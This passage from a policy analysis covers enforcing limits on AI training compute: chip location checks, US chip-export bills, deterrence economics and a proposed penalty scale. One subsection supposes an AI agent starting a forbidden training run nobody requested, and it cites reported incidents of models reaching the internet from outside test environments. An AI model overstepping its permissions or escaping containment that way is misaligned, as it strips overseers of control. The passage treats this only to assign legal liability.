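A slow reply is much weaker evidence of a chip's location, because the delay may come from a busy network or an indirect route. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, but the method is still imprecise near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a 2-millisecond reply to a server there would not show which country the chip was in.

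The location check also depends on the chip's key staying secret. If someone could extract the key from a chip in Shanghai, a cheap computer in Singapore could answer in the chip's place. A chip that is never connected to the internet can't answer at all, so the law would have to treat prolonged silence as a reason to investigate. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. The Commerce Department introduced rules against some of this remote access on 19 November 2026.

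#### What Nvidia already offers

Data centres that buy Nvidia's chips can now monitor them with the company's Fleet Intelligence software. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia's tracking technology estimates a chip's location from network delays and data from the chip. The customer installs the software, which can report a chip's location but cannot switch the chip off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs concluded at its launch that the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to use it.

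On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to install the software and use it in BIS audits. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but it has not disclosed any penalty for refusing, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

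The software covers more than 100,000 chips, or about 0.5 percent of the world's roughly 20 million frontier AI chips. It can confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but only for Nvidia's two newest generations. The chips in Operation Gatekeeper were H100s and H200s, which belong to an older generation, so they would have lacked that protection. Smugglers will not install the software, though honest cloud companies can use it to show that their chips are where they should be.

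### The two chip bills

Congress is close to making some of this compulsory. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* on 4 December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so both acts have a good chance of becoming law, but neither was law when she wrote.

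#### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether they have been diverted. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. It would also make chip companies report credible information about diversion.

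The requirement may prove weaker than its name suggests. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Commerce could choose between inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, because an operator who knew the date could borrow chips from another site or set up dummy servers. Commerce could fix this in its regulations without waiting for Congress.

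The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about his account. But Nvidia's own software makes it hard to argue that tracking cooperative customers is infeasible. The industry has a stronger case that the technology is untested, because nobody has shown that it works against an owner who attacks the chip or fakes its replies.

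Nvidia also worries that customers will see tracking as a back door. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed location tracking. Foreign buyers might choose a Chinese chip if they thought the US government could switch off an American one. A location check doesn't need an off switch, though, and Nvidia made its software open source so that customers could examine it. This addresses the fear of sabotage, but some customers may still not want the US government to know where their computers are.

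#### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Eastland reports that the AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The bill also has provisions against Chinese companies remotely using such chips in other countries. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an earlier version by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, and LegiScan's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) records a Senate version introduced on 30 April.

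David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post saying the bill would handicap the president's ability to position the United States against China. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, replied that AI chips matter to future wars and should face restrictions similar to those on arms exports. Mast's version would also let Congress block a licence by joint resolution. The president could veto the resolution, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, so the fixed ban would limit the president much more.

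A third bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, has passed the Senate but not the House. It would pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their tips and give BIS 60 days to open a formal investigation after a credible report. A treaty agency would need a far shorter deadline.

### What would carry over to a treaty

An AI treaty could use much of this enforcement system. BIS agents and their partners already know how to trace payments through shell companies and recognise false shipping papers, skills that would be just as useful against someone hiding chips inside the country. But the first half of a typical smuggling scheme is currently legal. Anyone in the United States may buy 2,400 H100s and keep them in a warehouse without telling the government. In a case like Hsu's, investigators have to show that the owner exported the chips illegally or was preparing to do so.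 Under the MIRI draft, holding more than 16 undeclared H100s would already be a violation and the seller would have reported the purchase, so agents could act while the chips were still in Texas.

The other large change would be in China. It has not agreed to America's export controls and has little reason to help enforce them, so its customs officers need not ask how H200s left the United States. As a treaty member, China would have to register imported chips and explain any without a matching sale. Chinese police could also search data centres that American officers cannot enter. This could make smuggling much less attractive to ordinary companies, which are now safe once the chips arrive. The treaty would help less if the Chinese state itself wanted the chips. Rounds' office says that some smuggled chips have reached Chinese military research institutions, and Beijing could promise to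 investigate such a case and then do nothing.

Location checks would need to be more precise for a treaty than for export controls. BIS mainly wants to know which country a chip is in, and timing the chip's reply to a server is often enough to establish that. A treaty agency has to know which building the chip is in. If the timing only places a chip within 200 km of a server in Dallas, the agency can't tell whether the chip is still in its declared data centre or in another building across town. Inspectors could shorten the delays by putting a trusted server inside each declared site, but a variation of even a few hundredths of a millisecond in the chip's response time would make the distance uncertain by several kilometres. Seals, cameras and physical counts would probably remain more reliable for detecting movements within a city.

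The Chip Security Act's tracking requirement would apply only to chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. If Congress wants the same system to support a treaty later, it should extend the requirement to chips sold in the United States. Otherwise the United States could know more about a data centre in Malaysia than about one in Virginia, and China would be unlikely to accept the tracking data as evidence of American compliance.

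## What penalties would deter violations?

Finding hidden chips will deter few people unless the owners expect to lose more than they could gain. The economist Gary Becker set out this condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who cares only about the average outcome will obey a law if:

- chance of punishment × penalty > gain from the violation

### Why a fine is not enough

Suppose a company expects to earn $10 billion from a forbidden model and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of punishment. The penalty then has to exceed:

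- $10 billion ÷ 0.10 = $100 billion

A few of the largest technology companies might be able to pay that. A company with $30 billion of assets could not, so a fine above $30 billion would deter it no more than a fine of $30 billion. With a 10 percent chance of being fined, it would lose $3 billion on average, and the violation would still be worth $7 billion.

The real chance of punishment could be much lower than 10 percent. Agents in Operation Gatekeeper seized chips equal to about 1.6 percent of the median estimate of how many chips are smuggled in a year. If a violator's chance of punishment were that low, the fine would have to exceed $625 billion to deter violations.

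The law can also take away the gain from a violation. If officials confiscate the model whenever they catch the company, it profits only when it isn't caught. The table shows the fine needed in each case to deter a violation that would earn the company $10 billion.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed if the company keeps its gain | Fine needed if it loses its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $100 billion | $90 billion |
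| 25 percent | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| 50 percent | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 80 percent | $12.5 billion | $2.5 billion |

If the company has a 10 percent chance of being caught, forfeiture barely reduces the fine needed to deter it, because the company keeps the model nine times out of ten. At 80 percent, forfeiture cuts the necessary fine to an amount that the company in the example could easily pay. But officials would have to find every copy of the model's weights, and the staff would still remember how they trained it.

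It is much better to stop a training run before there is a finished model to copy, especially if the drafters are right about the danger. A company that controlled a superintelligence might be powerful enough to ignore a court, and if it lost control, a fine could not undo the harm.

Revoking licences and imprisoning managers also help when a company can't pay a fine large enough to deter it. A company that loses its licence loses its future lawful profits, which may be worth more than everything it owns today. Prison punishes the people who decide to break the law, and a chief executive can't pass a prison sentence on to the shareholders. A company can pay its managers' fines, though, so the law should forbid companies and their insurers to pay them.

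### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the penalty. But the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that, in practice, the certainty of being caught deters far more than the severity of the sentence. He found little evidence that making long sentences longer has much effect.

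Later work mostly agrees. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), another review, found stronger evidence that more police reduce crime than that harsher sentences do. Lee and McCrary found that young offenders in Florida face much longer sentences from the day they turn 18, but their offending hardly falls at that point.

Harsher penalties can still deter some crime. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, estimated that California's repeat-offender law reduced arrests by 17 to 20 percent among people who already had two serious convictions. Those people faced at least 25 years in prison for another felony, so each crime prevented was expensive for California.

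This research concerns ordinary crime, and AI executives have better lawyers and more time to calculate than most offenders, but the evidence on companies is similar. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared Californian workplaces randomly selected for safety inspections with similar workplaces that were not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces. Simpson and colleagues (2014) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found that legal penalties alone had little or no clear effect, but that combining them with inspections and other measures worked better.

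Publicizing penalties may deter further violations at little expense. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studied press releases about serious safety violations in the United States and estimated that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces as much as 210 inspections would have. An AI agency should probably publish its penalties too, leaving out anything that would help others evade the agency.

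A government with limited money should therefore hire inspectors before it lengthens sentences. Raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 50 percent reduces the fine needed for deterrence in the example from $100 billion to $20 billion, without counting forfeiture.

### What existing laws and the Sanders–Casar bill provide

The mental element is the state of mind that a prosecutor must prove. Broadly, a person acts wilfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, knowingly if they know the relevant facts, recklessly if they consciously ignore a serious risk, and negligently if they miss a risk they should have noticed.

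| Law and offence | Mental element | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act: unlicensed nuclear material or plants | Wilful | 10 years; life if the person meant to harm the US or help a foreign country | $10,000, or $20,000 with that intent |
| Atomic Energy Act: developing or possessing an atomic weapon | Knowing | Life, with a minimum of 25 years | $2 million |
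| Chemical weapons Act: developing, possessing or using a chemical weapon | Knowing | Any number of years; life or the death penalty if someone dies | Usually $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company, or twice the gain or loss |
| Export Control Reform Act: exporting without a required licence | Wilful for a crime; none for a civil penalty | 20 years | $1 million for a crime; about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value for a civil penalty |
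| EU AI Act: breaking the rules on general-purpose models | Negligent or intentional | None | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act: banned practices, such as social scoring | None, though intent affects the fine | None | €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
| Sanders–Casar bill (not law): breaking its bans or pause | Reckless | 20 years | Fines, plus forfeiture of related assets |

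Where the table gives two amounts for a civil export penalty or an EU fine, the higher one normally applies. The lower one applies to small companies that break the EU's rule on banned practices.

The EU law already punishes developers who do not notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOP. But even the EU's large fines would not deter a very profitable violation. For a company with €50 billion of turnover, a fine of 3 percent would be €1.5 billion. If the chance of punishment were 10 percent, that fine would deter only violations that gained the company less than €150 million.

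#### Is the bill as strict as nuclear law?

Sanders and Casar describe their bill's maximum sentence of 20 years as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is wrong for the offence they name. The Atomic Energy Act (42 U.S.C. § 2272) sets a minimum sentence of 25 years for developing an atomic weapon, five years longer than the bill's maximum.

A separate law against helping a terrorist group's nuclear weapons programme carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, as does the law against wilfully breaking export controls. The sponsors could accurately have compared their bill with either law.

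Prosecutors would have to prove less about a defendant's state of mind under the bill than under section 2272. Section 2272 requires proof that the defendant knowingly took part in developing or possessing a nuclear weapon. Under the bill, recklessness would be enough to imprison certain company decision-makers and people acting outside a company, according to Tom's Guide.

A recklessness standard is risky to combine with the bill's ban on "precursor" traits, which some existing systems already seem to have. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the ban covers possessing or funding such a system as well as developing or deploying it, and that one of the six traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In a press release reprinted by the Orlando Advocate, the sponsors claim that today's models "can automate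 research to build smarter AI". An executive who had read the release would struggle to deny knowing about the risk, and an investor might too.

Congress could avoid the problem by applying the recklessness standard only to measurable limits, such as a FLOP total. For the listed traits, the department could first notify a company in writing that its system qualified, and ignoring that notice would be the crime.

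Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" limited to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better ones. A narrower ban would be easier to explain to a jury, but it would need to define recursive self-improvement, a term the present bill uses only once and does not define.

### A scale from late paperwork to a banned run

Article IX of the MIRI draft requires proportionate penalties but gives no figures. Proportionate penalties also help with deterrence. If keeping a hidden cluster carried the same sentence as using it for a banned run, someone who already had the cluster would face no additional penalty for starting the run.

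American courts would also reject some extreme penalties for paperwork violations. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a man had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without reporting it. The money was lawfully his, and the Supreme Court held that confiscating all of it would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. Confiscating a university's $500,000 cluster because the university registered it a month late could be unconstitutional for the same reason.

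The scale below uses the MIRI draft's limits. Its figures are suggestions that borrow from the laws above.

| Violation | Who is liable | What officials must prove | Maximum penalty | Attempt and conspiracy covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration, made before officials ask | Owner | It was late | Civil fine of 1 percent of the chips' value per week | No |
| Careless false declaration | Owner | Negligence | Civil fine of 10 percent of the chips' value | No |
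| Refusing a lawful inspection or breaking a seal | Company, and whoever ordered or did it | Knowledge | 2 years; immediate shutdown | Yes |
| Keeping an undeclared cluster | Owner, and managers who knew | Knowledge of the chips and their capacity | 5 years; forfeiture of the chips | Yes |
| Unapproved training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Company, and whoever directed the run | Knowledge of the run's size and lack of approval | 5 years; loss of licence | Yes |
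| Reckless training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Company, and the managers responsible | Conscious disregard of a serious risk | 10 years; forfeiture of the model; fine equal to the expected gain | No |
| Deliberate training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Company, organisers, and anyone who knowingly gave substantial help | Knowledge of the run's size and the ban | 20 years; forfeiture of the model and chips; loss of licence; fine of three times the expected gain | Yes |

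Officials should not have to prove the owner's state of mind to penalize a late declaration, because the penalty is only a fine. A university with 16 H100s would pay up to $5,000 a week, and a company with 10,000 would pay up to $3.1 million a week. Either could avoid further fines by filing the declaration.

A prison sentence should also require proof that the violator knew the facts that made their conduct illegal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for owning an unregistered machine gun because the government had not proved that he knew his rifle could fire automatically. A chip owner could similarly claim not to have known how fast their chips were. Prosecutors could respond with an invoice for the chips or a letter from the agency explaining how to count them.

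The requirement to prove knowledge also protects junior staff. A technician who replaced a fan in a forbidden cluster would commit no crime unless they knew what the cluster was for. An engineer who wrote the training code would probably know the run's size, and following a manager's orders should not be a defence.

A fine of three times the expected gain, plus forfeiture, would deter the company in the earlier example if it had at least a 25 percent chance of being caught. Prosecutors could prove the expected gain from the company's own forecasts. If they found none, the law could use the cost of the run as a minimum.

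The statute should punish attempts, because waiting for the finished model would defeat its purpose. Congress would have to write this in explicitly, since federal law has no general offence of attempt. A prosecutor would normally need to show that the defendant intended the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Loading training code onto undeclared chips would be enough, but reading about distributed training would not. Conspiracy usually requires only an agreement and sometimes a first act, so officers could arrest a group that had agreed on a banned training run and begun ordering chips.

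#### Splitting a run

A developer could save a model after every 9 × 10²¹ FLOP, call each stage a separate run and never ask for permission. After 112 stages, the total would pass 10²⁴ FLOP. The statute should therefore add together all the training that contributes to one model, whichever company does it.

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and it is a crime to divide a payment into smaller amounts to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the defendant knew splitting payments was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year. An AI law could likewise punish anyone who divides a training run to avoid a limit, even if they did not know that doing so was illegal.

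Someone who improves a model they downloaded may not know how much training it has already had, so they should be able to rely on the published figure unless they have reason to doubt it. Laboratories in one university that train unrelated models should not have to combine their training totals.

#### Honest error

An approved run might also exceed its limit by accident. Suppose a company has permission for 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP but has to repeat part of the work after equipment fails. The run would use the remaining 5 percent below the ceiling in about 14 hours on 1,000 H100s. On 100,000, it would do so in just over eight minutes, so the company would need software that stopped the run automatically.

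If the software failed and the company stopped the run and reported the mistake within a day, the agency should confiscate the model that exceeded the limit but impose no penalty for a first error. It should treat a second error as negligence. Otherwise companies could deliberately commit several small violations a year and report them as accidents.

#### When an AI agent starts the run

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instructions, might start a forbidden training run that nobody requested. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that the hacking incidents at Anthropic and Meta cited by Sanders's office began when models reached the internet, from outside companies' test environments in Anthropic's case and through a badly configured test in Meta's. None of these models started a forbidden training run, but the same loss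 of control could let one do so.

Criminal law cannot punish an AI agent, so prosecutors would have to look at what people knew. The operator should pay a civil penalty for any forbidden run its agent starts, even if the operator took reasonable precautions, because it chose to use the agent and can improve the controls. The statute should explicitly treat the agent's actions as the operator's, because courts hold companies responsible for their employees and an AI agent is not an employee.

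A manager should face prison only if they ignored a serious risk. A first misconfigured test might be negligent. Running the same test again without fixing it would probably be reckless, and letting the run continue after discovering the mistake would be deliberate. The company should also have to tell the agency within an hour of discovering it, because a large cluster could finish the run the same day.

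If the agent breaks into someone else's data centre, the centre's owner is a victim and should be liable only for ignoring known security weaknesses or for letting the run continue after noticing it.

### Should the law dissolve a company?

The Sanders–Casar bill threatens companies with what its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". According to MeriTalk, a company punished this way would have to dissolve, lose its charter and permanently stop doing business. Shareholders could lose their whole investment, which would give them and the board a strong reason to supervise managers.

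However, dissolution also punishes employees and customers who did nothing wrong, and it is much harder to undo than a fine if the conviction was a mistake. A federal jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing an investigation into Enron, an energy company. The firm, which had employed about 85,000 people worldwide, gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the business.

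A government may also hesitate to carry out the threat. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks. President Trump then intervened, and the department lifted the ban in July after ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow and replaced its board. The ban won these concessions, but lifting it also showed other companies that they could negotiate. An AI company with government contracts and hundreds of millions of users would probably expect similar treatment.

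Dissolving a company would also create a practical problem for a treaty, because the agency would lose an owner it knew how to monitor and the company's chips and researchers would go elsewhere. It would usually be better to suspend the licence, put outside administrators in charge, remove the managers responsible and sell the chips to owners the agency already inspects. Dissolution should remain available for a company that exists mainly to break the law or that deliberately starts a second banned run.

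The law should treat a forfeited model differently from ordinary property, because a government that kept it would gain the forbidden capability. Other members might also suspect that the government had allowed the violation to obtain it. Once officials have preserved the evidence for trial, the law should require them to destroy every copy while foreign inspectors watch.

### Leniency for people who report themselves

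Becker's condition suggests how much a government must reduce the penalty for companies that report themselves. If a company that hides a violation has a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion fine, it will lose $100 million on average, so it will report itself only if the penalty for doing so is lower. Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) showed that a government can offer this lower penalty without weakening deterrence, because the violator still expects to lose about as much as before. The government also saves the cost of an investigation.

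The best precedent is American competition law, under which the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can avoid prosecution. In 1993 the Justice Department made this nearly automatic for companies that come forward before an investigation begins, and applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. The programme works partly because each member fears that another will confess first.

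A hidden training project may involve only one company, so the agency would have to make individuals, rather than companies, fear that someone else will report first. It could reserve full immunity for the first engineer, chip seller or landlord to report the project, and offer later ones only a shorter sentence.

Leniency for companies should have stricter conditions, because otherwise a company could finish a forbidden model, learn what it wanted and then confess for a small fine. To qualify, a company should have to report before officials begin investigating, stop the run immediately, surrender every copy and name the people responsible. A company that reports after finishing a deliberate run might receive a lower fine but should still lose the model and its licence to train.

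### When harsh sentences backfire

People may be less willing to report a colleague who could spend decades in prison, and a jury may hesitate to convict a young researcher if the minimum sentence is 25 years. Either effect would lower the chance of punishment, which the evidence suggests matters more for deterrence than severity, the other factor in Becker's formula. A maximum of 20 years with no minimum would let judges give an organiser a longer sentence than an assistant.

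Harsh sentences could also drive researchers abroad. A country can punish its own citizens for some conduct overseas, and the American nuclear weapons offence already applies outside the United States. In October 2022, the Commerce Department barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. In response, ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Such a rule can influence people who want to go home or keep working for international companies.

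A penalty would have little effect on a foreign researcher who moved permanently to a country outside the treaty. Extradition normally requires both countries to treat the conduct as a crime, so each member should adopt the same basic offences. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking requires a member to prosecute a suspect it does not extradite. An AI treaty could apply that rule between the United States and China, which have no extradition treaty.

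Researchers may leave the country even if prison sentences are mild, because they want to continue their work. Offering them well-paid jobs in permitted research would probably persuade more of them to stay than adding ten years to a sentence they don't expect to receive.

### Violators protected by a state

Some governments would protect violators. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold nuclear weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. He confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. Khan spent about five years under house arrest, but Pakistan never let American or IAEA investigators question him directly.

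Other countries could freeze such a person's foreign assets and arrest them if they travelled, but an arrest can provoke retaliation. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive, at America's request in December 2018, and China detained two Canadians days later. All three went home in September 2021 after Meng reached a deal with American prosecutors. A similar arrest over an AI run could provoke retaliation between two countries that would still need to cooperate on inspections.

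A note to *Article IX* suggests that treaty members might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build a superintelligence. The International Criminal Court tries such crimes under the Rome Statute, which states adopted in 1998 (not 1988, as the note has it). The statute currently requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so a training run would not qualify without an amendment. The United States and China are not members of the court, and an amendment would not bind members that rejected it.

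If the US or Chinese government ran the forbidden project itself, its prosecutors would be unlikely to act while the same leaders held power. Congress could make later prosecution possible by extending the time limit, which is five years for most federal crimes, to 20 years for AI violations. Officials who joined a secret run would then have to consider whether a future government might prosecute them. A president could still pardon them before leaving office. In China, prosecution would depend on the Communist Party's leaders, whatever time limit the law set.
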